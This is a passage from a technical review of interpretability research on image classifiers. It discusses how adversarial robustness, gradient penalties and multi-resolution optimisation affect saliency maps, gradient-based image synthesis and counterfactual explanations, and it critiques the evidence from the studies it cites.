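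They also argued that if people can't read a gradient without smoothing it, the cause may be the model's vulnerability and capacity to overfit.

With the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), for example, SmoothGrad leaves the ripple in place and gives a slope of about 1. Penalised training would tend to remove the ripple, so that the actual slope becomes about 1. Removing the ripple is an improvement if it comes from overfitting, as in Nakkiran's example of a network that had memorised wrong labels. If it comes from faint patterns that help to predict the class, it isn't clearly a fault, and removing it should reduce accuracy.

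### Why robust training changes the gradient

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a simple case in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose each example has one strong input, which is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time, and 10,000 faint inputs. Each faint input has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 or −0.04, depending on the class. The sign of a single faint input matches the class less than 52% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the class more than 99.99% of the time.

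An attacker who can shift every input by 0.08 turns each mean of 0.04 into −0.04, so the average almost always gives the wrong label. The strong input keeps its sign under any change smaller than 1. For a linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues proved that standard training gives over 99% accuracy on ordinary examples but under 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% in both cases. Any classifier, linear or not, that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary examples is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

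Standard training spreads the gradient over the 10,000 faint inputs, while adversarial training concentrates it on the strong one, so the two saliency maps are completely different. Both are correct because the classifiers use different evidence.

Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the loss gradients of networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The gradients of robust networks followed edges and other visible features, while those of standard networks looked like noise. The researchers called these experiments "only exploratory". Two years later, the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) still noted that claims about how well robust vision models match human perception rested mostly on visualisations.

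A geometric explanation comes from Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Take a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x. The smallest change that alters its decision on picture x has length

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the picture and the weights. The weights are also the input gradient. For a picture of a given length, the classifier is therefore more robust when its gradient looks more like the picture, or like its negative. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment. They proved a similar relation for ReLU networks, with an error term that depends partly on the constants, or biases, that the network adds in each layer.

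Across ImageNet networks trained with gradient penalties of different strengths, the median alignment between gradient and picture rose with the median robustness. On digits, it rose and then levelled off. But for individual ImageNet pictures, alignment and robustness were not visibly correlated, and the product of gradient and picture was negative about as often as positive. The relation therefore holds for a network as a whole and can't be used to tell which of its saliency maps to trust.

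Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. A black region, with pixel values of zero, adds nothing to w·x, even if the map correctly shows that the absence of a stroke there matters. Alignment also depends on how the software encodes colours. A map that exactly copied the picture would have the highest possible alignment without explaining anything about the classification.

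### Training for the look of the gradient

If robustness makes a network's gradients resemble pictures, training a network to have such gradients might make it robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to match saliency maps from a robust model and found that they became more robust. But their training loss also penalised large gradients, and the model that supplied the target maps had itself been adversarially trained.

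Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, ran a cleaner test with neither a robust model nor a penalty on gradient size. For each class c, they chose a target direction t_c and trained on unperturbed pictures with the loss

L(x) + λ × sum over classes of [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), t_c)],

where f_c is the logit of class c and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The simplest target was r_c − x, which points from the current picture x to one fixed training picture r_c of the class. The most elaborate came from a diffusion model and showed how to change the picture to make the class more probable. The table shows their results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

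| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack, Euclidean length 0.5 | Accuracy under attack, eight brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients aimed at one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean attacks | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, eight-level attacks | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

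On STL, a data set with only 5,000 training pictures, the diffusion targets gave 66.0% accuracy under Euclidean attack, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. They reduced ordinary accuracy from 74.4% to 55.9% on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 80.5% to 85.8% with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model had learned a lot about natural images, which may partly explain these results.

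Ganz and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients lead to robustness. Their experiments support this for the gradients they trained, but the fixed-picture target shows that such gradients may explain little. For each class c, this target is r_c − x, where x is the input and r_c is the fixed picture for that class. Since r_c − x is the gradient of −½‖x − r_c‖², a network that matched the target exactly would score each class by how close the input is to r_c. The difference between the logits of classes a and b would then have the gradient r_a − r_b, which is the same for every input. The −x term would put a negative of the input into every class's map, but it would cancel whenever the network compared two classes.

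The trained network can't have matched the targets exactly, because the cosine ignores the gradient's length and a network that only compared pictures with a single example per class would classify poorly. But this is a concrete case of the shared term that Srinivas and Fleuret described.

### Gradient size and image edges

Gradient penalties that worked on small pictures had performed poorly on ImageNet until Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba tried them on newer networks in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024). They first measured the loss gradients of published models on 10,000 pictures, summing the absolute values of each gradient's entries. The sum averaged 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one, so by the linear estimate the same sign step would raise the standard network's loss 53 times as much. For Swin-B, a vision transformer,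 the averages were 3,892 and 37.

These averages don't show how the total differed between pictures. In the standard ResNet-50, a ten-step attack failed on only 0.25% of pictures, and the total for those pictures averaged 0.03. The network was probably so certain about them that the loss was almost flat.

They then trained Swin-B with a penalty on this total, using only natural pictures. The penalised network classified 51.6% of pictures correctly under attacks of four brightness levels, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained network. A penalised training step took about two and a half times as long as an ordinary one but 37% less time than an adversarial one.

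The penalty's effect on accuracy depended heavily on the type of unit in the network. A ResNet-50 with ReLUs trained with the penalty had an accuracy of only 16.9% on ordinary pictures and 6.8% under attack. With smooth GELUs in place of the ReLUs, the same penalty gave 60.3% and 30.0%. Adversarial training worked about equally well with either. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and double backpropagation doesn't account for these jumps. Etmann and colleagues had penalised a ResNet50 with some success, so the problem seems to arise when the penalty is strong enough to compete with adversarial training.

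Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared saliency maps with edge maps, which show how abruptly brightness changes around each pixel. The correlation was −0.45 for the standard Swin-B, so its gradient tended to be larger in flat regions than at edges. The correlation was +0.56 for both robust versions.

To test whether aligning gradients with edges makes a network robust, they trained another network to align its logit gradients with the edge map, without penalising the gradients' size. It reached 35.0% accuracy under attack, about 60% of the accuracy achieved with adversarial training.

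| Training of Swin-B | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Correlation of logit gradient with edges | Correlation of loss gradient with edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge-directed | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 | +0.39 |

### Whether edge-like maps explain more than the picture

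Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no classifier, can produce images that pass for saliency maps. A map that follows edges may therefore reveal little about the network.

The concern is clearest for the edge-directed network, which was trained towards the same edge map for every class. Its maps for "panda" and "ostrich" on the same picture were therefore meant to look alike, and whatever they share can't explain why the network predicted one class over the other. The network's correlation with edges fits this, since it was much lower for the loss gradient, where shared terms cancel (0.39 compared with 0.61).

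For the penalised and adversarially trained networks, the loss gradient followed edges as closely as the logit gradient did. Their response to edges therefore affects the relative scores of the classes, rather than just shifting every class's score equally. A correlation of 0.56 means edges account for only about a third of the variation in these maps, on the logarithmic scale used for the comparison. The rest may include information about which edges matter.

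Other evidence suggests that penalising gradients does make saliency maps easier to interpret, at least in simple cases. Both blocks of a BlockMNIST image contain strong edges, so an edge detector would mark both, but the saliency maps of Shah and colleagues' robust networks highlighted only the digit.

Such controls matter most in applications, where a plausible map easily persuades people. *Secure Diagnostics* (2025) adapted robust ImageNet models to X-rays, found that their maps focused on bones and fracture lines, and concluded that robust models "truly learn human-relevant features". But the outline of a bone is one of the strongest edges in an X-ray, and a fracture line is an edge too. A more convincing test would compare the saliency maps with an edge map of the same X-ray, and check whether a fracture is brighter in the saliency map than an equally sharp edge that is irrelevant to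 the diagnosis.

### Four claims about the maps

Researchers who say that robust training improves saliency maps may mean that the maps look cleaner, are more stable, are more faithful, or help people predict or correct the model. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi trained networks on pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette in three ways: standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the feature maps after the network's first stage. The table gives their results for plain gradient maps. Sparsity is 0 if all pixels are equally bright and close to 1 if a few pixels hold nearly all the brightness. Output instability compares changes in the map with changes in the logits. Lower instability and higher faithfulness are better.

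| Data and training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, standard | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Clothing, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Clothing, adversarial with blur | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blur | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
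| Imagenette, standard | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial with blur | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

The best-supported claim is that the maps become cleaner. Adversarial training made them much sparser on clothing and CIFAR-10, though hardly at all on Imagenette. In a 2026 study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps from the first two data sets without knowing which network had produced them. They scored whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.08 for standard training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the blur. When the three maps were shown side by side, 58% chose the blurred network's map as the most comprehensible and 15% chose the standard network's. However, Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients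 look less natural again when a network is excessively robust.

Whether adversarial training makes maps more stable depends on how stability is defined. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the pictures without changing the prediction, adversarial training kept the maps more alike, and the blur helped further. On output instability, though, the standard networks had the best scores on all three data sets. The researchers interpret this as a hidden drawback of adversarial training, but the measure may exaggerate it. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is meant to reduce, so the score can rise even if the map changes no more than before. Pixels with attributions near zero, which are common in sparse maps, also produce large relative changes.

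The faithfulness test removes the pixels that are brightest in the saliency map, fills the gaps with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels, and measures how much the network's performance drops. Adversarial training alone made little difference to the plain gradient's faithfulness score. It raised the score for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 (from 0.42 to 0.49) and Imagenette (from 0.33 to 0.40), but not on clothing images.

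These comparisons between networks are hard to interpret because a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels scores higher with any map. Testing a random ranking of pixels on each network would show how much of the difference is due to the map. The main support for the claim is therefore the high DiffROAR scores of robust networks, because DiffROAR compares pixels within one network's maps.

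Ratings are poor evidence that saliency maps help people. The 65 students also rated whether a map made them trust the classification, and the average rose from 2.02 for standard training to 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with the blur. On CIFAR-10, the two networks with the higher trust ratings had error rates of 19–20%, compared with 9% for the standard network. The students had no way to know this, and neither of the questions they were asked had a right answer.

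To test interpretability directly, experimenters could ask people to predict the classifier's output after part of a picture is removed, or to find a flaw planted in its training data. Some participants would see the classifier's saliency map, some an edge map and some only the picture. If the first group did no better than the others, they would have learned nothing useful about the classifier from the cleaner map.

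A network with natural-looking gradients may still not classify pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks classify like people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to make it disagree with another classifier.

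The average of 50% follows from the design, since exactly one of the two classifiers must agree with whatever a person chooses. But a classifier with human-like categories would have done much better than its rivals, and none of the four did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues didn't study saliency maps, but their results are a reason not to guess a robust network's answers from our own.

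### A map of a different model

Penalised and adversarially trained networks are different models from the ones they replace, so their maps don't explain the originals. On Imagenette, the standard network was right on 96.3% of pictures and the adversarially trained network with blur on 66.6%, so they gave different answers on at least 29.7% of the pictures. For those pictures, the cleaner map explains a different answer from the one the standard network gave. Even where two networks agree, their reasons may differ, as in the example with one strong and 10,000 faint inputs.

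Getting a clean map probably doesn't usually reduce accuracy this much. On the full ImageNet task, with 1,000 classes, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' networks lost about 6 percentage points with the gradient penalty and 7 with adversarial training, and they resisted much stronger attacks. The Imagenette networks were small, and adversarial training raised their accuracy under attack only from 1.6% to 12.2%, so the training method itself may have caused the larger loss.

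A developer who has not yet chosen a classifier might give up a few points of accuracy for one that is harder to fool and has clearer gradients. But an investigator who wants to know why a classifier already in use misread an X-ray must work with that classifier's gradients, however noisy they look.

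## When following the gradient does change the picture visibly

A sign step of one brightness level is too faint for people to see, whatever pattern it contains. Gradient ascent on pixels takes the change much further. It starts from a picture x, moves it a short way along the gradient of a chosen class's logit, recomputes the gradient at the new picture, and repeats:

x ← x + η∇f(x),

where η sets the length of each step. A limit on the total change usually keeps the result within a fixed distance of the starting picture. If the gradient contained visible features of the class, they should build up over many steps.

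With a standard network, taking more steps along the gradient is not enough to produce recognizable features of the target class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, allowed a total change with a Euclidean length of 40, on pictures whose values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, that is about 0.10 per value, or 26 brightness levels, which is easy to see. The result was a grainy version of the starting picture, without coherent features of the target class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) likewise describes the changes made by following a non-robust classifier's gradient as meaningless. Researchers have produced recognizable features by changing the network or by restricting how the picture may change.

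### Robust classifiers as image generators

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 adversarially and generated pictures using gradient steps alone. They started each picture from a random sample of a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, then took 60 steps that lowered the loss for that class. The results looked like dogs, birds or cliffs, although the classifier correctly classified only 45% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

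On ImageNet, the generated pictures had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. This score is high when a separate classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels are varied. But their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the pictures' statistics with those of real photographs, was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too and so make the scoring classifier more confident. The high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures are realistic.

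The class information already in the starting images can't explain the whole effect, because the same kind of steps also turned photographs of other classes and hand-drawn sketches into pictures resembling the target class. The visible features must then have come from the robust network's gradient.

The features added this way were not always right for the picture. In one test, the researchers shrank photographs eightfold and used the robust classifier to restore the detail. The restored pictures looked much sharper than ordinary enlargements, but most of the added detail was apparently plausible rather than correct, because they were hardly closer to the originals (21.53 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 21.30 for the enlargements).

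Kaur and colleagues asked whether the effect depends on adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of a picture. At each step, they in effect followed a SmoothGrad map made from 20 copies, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, well above the usual level for such maps. Visible features of the target class appeared, as they had with adversarial training. More noise tended to produce a single object, while less noise scattered parts of it around the picture.

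This suggests that robustness matters more than the method used to achieve it, which fits Srinivas and colleagues' account of robust gradients. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures without scores, and some of them aren't coherent as a whole, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. Because the underlying network was trained on noisy pictures, the experiment also doesn't show that averaging alone would bring out the same features in a standard network.

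### Penalising changes inside the classifier

Satkiewicz and colleagues got visible bird features from a standard network by changing its backward pass. Other researchers have kept the exact gradient and restricted the edit instead. Elliott and colleagues suspected that adversarial perturbations exploit an instability in deep networks, in which a tiny change to the pixels can grow from layer to layer. They searched for an altered picture x′ that minimises

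(M(x′) − T)² + a × (sum over layers of ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖²) + b × ‖x′ − x‖².

M is the original class's score minus its closest rival's score, and T is a negative target for M, so the first term pushes the classifier to a different answer. The middle term penalises changes to C_l(x), the activations in layer l, and the last term keeps the pixels close to the original. In most of the tests, a was 10,000 and b was 1.

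The size of the change at each pixel then served as a saliency map. The table compares these maps with and without the penalty on activations.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in drawing a box around the object | 0.46 | 0.43 | lower |
| Deletion test | 0.10 | 0.07 | lower |
| Insertion test | 0.42 | 0.54 | higher |
| Brightest point lies on the object | 81.2% | 85.1% | higher |

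The gains may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose which layers to penalise by running the same tests on the first 500 to 1,000 images. But the penalty did move the changes off the background and onto the object. The penalty used only the classifier's own layers, so the object's location could not have come from a second network. When Elliott and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, the maps spread to other objects and textures and then mostly disappeared.

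However, people still could not see the edits. The researchers conclude that instability is only part of the explanation, and that many tiny changes can add up to a new label even when the network's activations stay stable. A perturbation can therefore be in the right place without containing anything a person would recognise.

### Optimising several resolutions at once

Stanislav Fort and colleagues did get recognisable pictures from unmodified networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, wrote the change to a picture as a sum of 224 grids, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224 pixels:

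P = P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄,

with each grid enlarged to full size before the addition. Gradient steps then adjust all the grids at the same time.

The finest grid alone can produce any picture, so the other grids add no new possibilities, but they do change where each step leads. Suppose one value in a coarse grid covers a block of s × s pixels. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of those pixels, so a step moves the whole block in proportion to s² times their average gradient. A checkerboard pattern in the gradient averages to zero and has no effect on the coarse grid. But if the average gradient in a 32 × 32 block is even a hundredth of the typical pixel gradient, the coarse grid multiplies that average by 1,024. The change shared by the whole block is then about ten times as large as the pixel-by-pixel changes from the finest grid.

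Fort and Lakshminarayanan used this method on seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers at once and, starting from a class label, produced pictures that people can recognise. During the search, they also randomly shifted the picture by up to five pixels and added strong noise. When they split the target between "geyser" and "lakeside", the picture blended the two. They asked two AI systems, GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, what eight of the pictures showed, and both identified all eight correctly. Those answers are doubtful evidence, because the same paper used multi-resolution changes to fool both systems about other pictures. Asking people who didn't know the target classes would be a better test.

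A comparison that used CLIP to make a picture matching a caption about the University of Cambridge gives some idea of which ingredient matters. Ordinary gradient steps produced pure noise. Adding random noise to the pixels gave a hint of structure, and adding random shifts as well made the shapes of buildings visible. The whole picture became clear only when all the resolutions were used too. The shifts may help because they cancel patterns tied to exact pixel positions, such as the checkerboards that pooling leaves in a gradient.

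In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) developed the method further with CLIP. In 100 steps, it produced volcanoes, night scenes and national flags from captions. It could also recover the main content and style of a photograph from the 512 numbers CLIP uses to represent it. Fort and Whitaker usually combined three CLIP models, though one was enough, and a few models worked badly for no obvious reason. They also added captions that discouraged written text and encouraged attractive lighting, which accounts for some of the pictures' appeal.

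One of their arguments is that the pictures have the same spectrum as natural images, with power falling as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency. The method would produce this spectrum even if the gradients were white noise. A grid with r values a side multiplies the patterns it can represent by about (224/r)², and a wave of frequency f needs a grid with at least 2f values a side. Adding up the contributions of all such grids multiplies the wave's amplitude by a factor roughly proportional to 1/f, and so its power by a factor roughly proportional to 1/f².

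It would look like clouds, however, and the weighting is the same for every class and caption, so the shape of a volcano must come from the models. This is the best evidence that the gradients of standard models contain visible content which ordinary steps hide under grain. For classifiers, the evidence comes from a few pictures, and these can't explain the decision of any one network because each was made with seven networks together.

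A classifier can also remain sensitive to invisible changes even when following its gradient produces recognisable content. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained classifiers to take several resolutions of a picture as input, and ordinary gradient steps on these classifiers produced recognisable apples and mountains. They proposed that a model with such gradients will also be robust. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), using stronger attacks that changed pixel values by up to eight brightness levels. Accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62% and 48% under the standard attacks.

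### Counterfactual images along a robust path

A counterfactual image is a picture altered so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. It is meant to show what would have to be different in the picture for the classifier's answer to change. Many methods use an image generator to keep the result realistic, but a generator can also produce adversarial examples.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* tries to prevent this by measuring distance inside a second, robust network. The squared distance between two similar pictures u and v is

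sum over layers of ‖h_k(u) − h_k(v)‖² / N_k,

where h_k gives the activations in layer k of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and N_k is their number. The method builds a path of about ten generated pictures, from the original to a real example of the target class, and adjusts the path to make the sum of these squared distances small. It then releases the far end and pulls it back towards the original, while a term for the classifier's loss keeps it in the target class.

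The paper argues that robust features follow human perception and make adversarial changes add a lot to the distance. The first claim is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from the formula, because robust training makes a network's activations insensitive to invisible changes, so such changes add little to the distance. The path probably stays realistic in large part because of the generator and the choice to start at a real picture of the target class.

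The results on animal faces, with a classifier based on the standard VGG-19 network, were good on most measures:

| Measure | Best earlier method | Robust path | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 12.7 | 8.3 | lower |
| FID computed with a robust network | 28.3 | 9.1 | lower |
| Perceptual distance from the original (LPIPS) | 0.59 | 0.24 | lower |
| Euclidean pixel distance from the original | 0.73 | 1.14 | lower |
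| Pictures that reached the target class | 98% | 95% | higher |

The method's lead is largest when the measure uses robust features, which the method also optimises, although the evaluation used a different robust network. The earlier method with the smallest pixel distance minimises that distance directly, and the paper reports that its edits were mostly adversarial.

### Whether the classifier relies on what changed

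These measures cover how realistic and how close the pictures are, so a picture can score well on all of them without showing why the classifier gave its answer. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by a faint texture in the fur. A generator trained on real animals draws that texture together with a dog's muzzle and ears. The path from cat to dog will then change all three, and a viewer will naturally conclude that the classifier relies on the muzzle.

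In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, a simpler method's FID improved from 25.4 to 13.2 when it was used to explain a robust classifier instead of a standard one. The robust path reached 8.5 with a standard classifier. The paper concludes that its results depend mainly on the robust distance, whether or not the explained classifier is robust. This helps produce convincing pictures, but it means the visible changes may reveal little about the classifier.

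The classifier does help determine where the path stops. When its loss had a very small, fixed weight, only 37% of the paths ended in the target class, compared with 95% when the weight rose during the search. But this doesn't show which of the changes along the way affected the classifier's output.

A control would change only the classifier and keep the generator, the robust network and the starting pictures the same. Experimenters could train one classifier on photographs in which every dog wears a red collar and no cat does, and another on photographs in which collars are unrelated to the species. The generator must have learned to draw collars for the test to be fair. After confirming that the first classifier depends on the collar, they would compare the edits produced with each classifier. If the method reveals what a classifier uses, the edits for the first should add collars and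 leave the muzzles mostly alone. If both sets of edits change the muzzle in the same way, the change comes from the generator and the robust network.

Experimenters should also test each part of an edit separately on the classifier itself. They could put the new muzzle into the original picture and measure how far the logit moves, then restore the old muzzle in the edited picture and measure again. They should do the same with any faint pattern that remains after removing the visible changes, because an edit can contain both a convincing ear and an invisible perturbation that causes most of the change in the logit.

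Simple gradient steps sometimes reveal a dependence that nobody intended. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras and used it to turn zebras into horses. One version failed, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky. The method used no generator or second network, so the link between horses and sky probably comes from that classifier's training. One could confirm this by changing only the sky in photographs of horses and measuring the logit.
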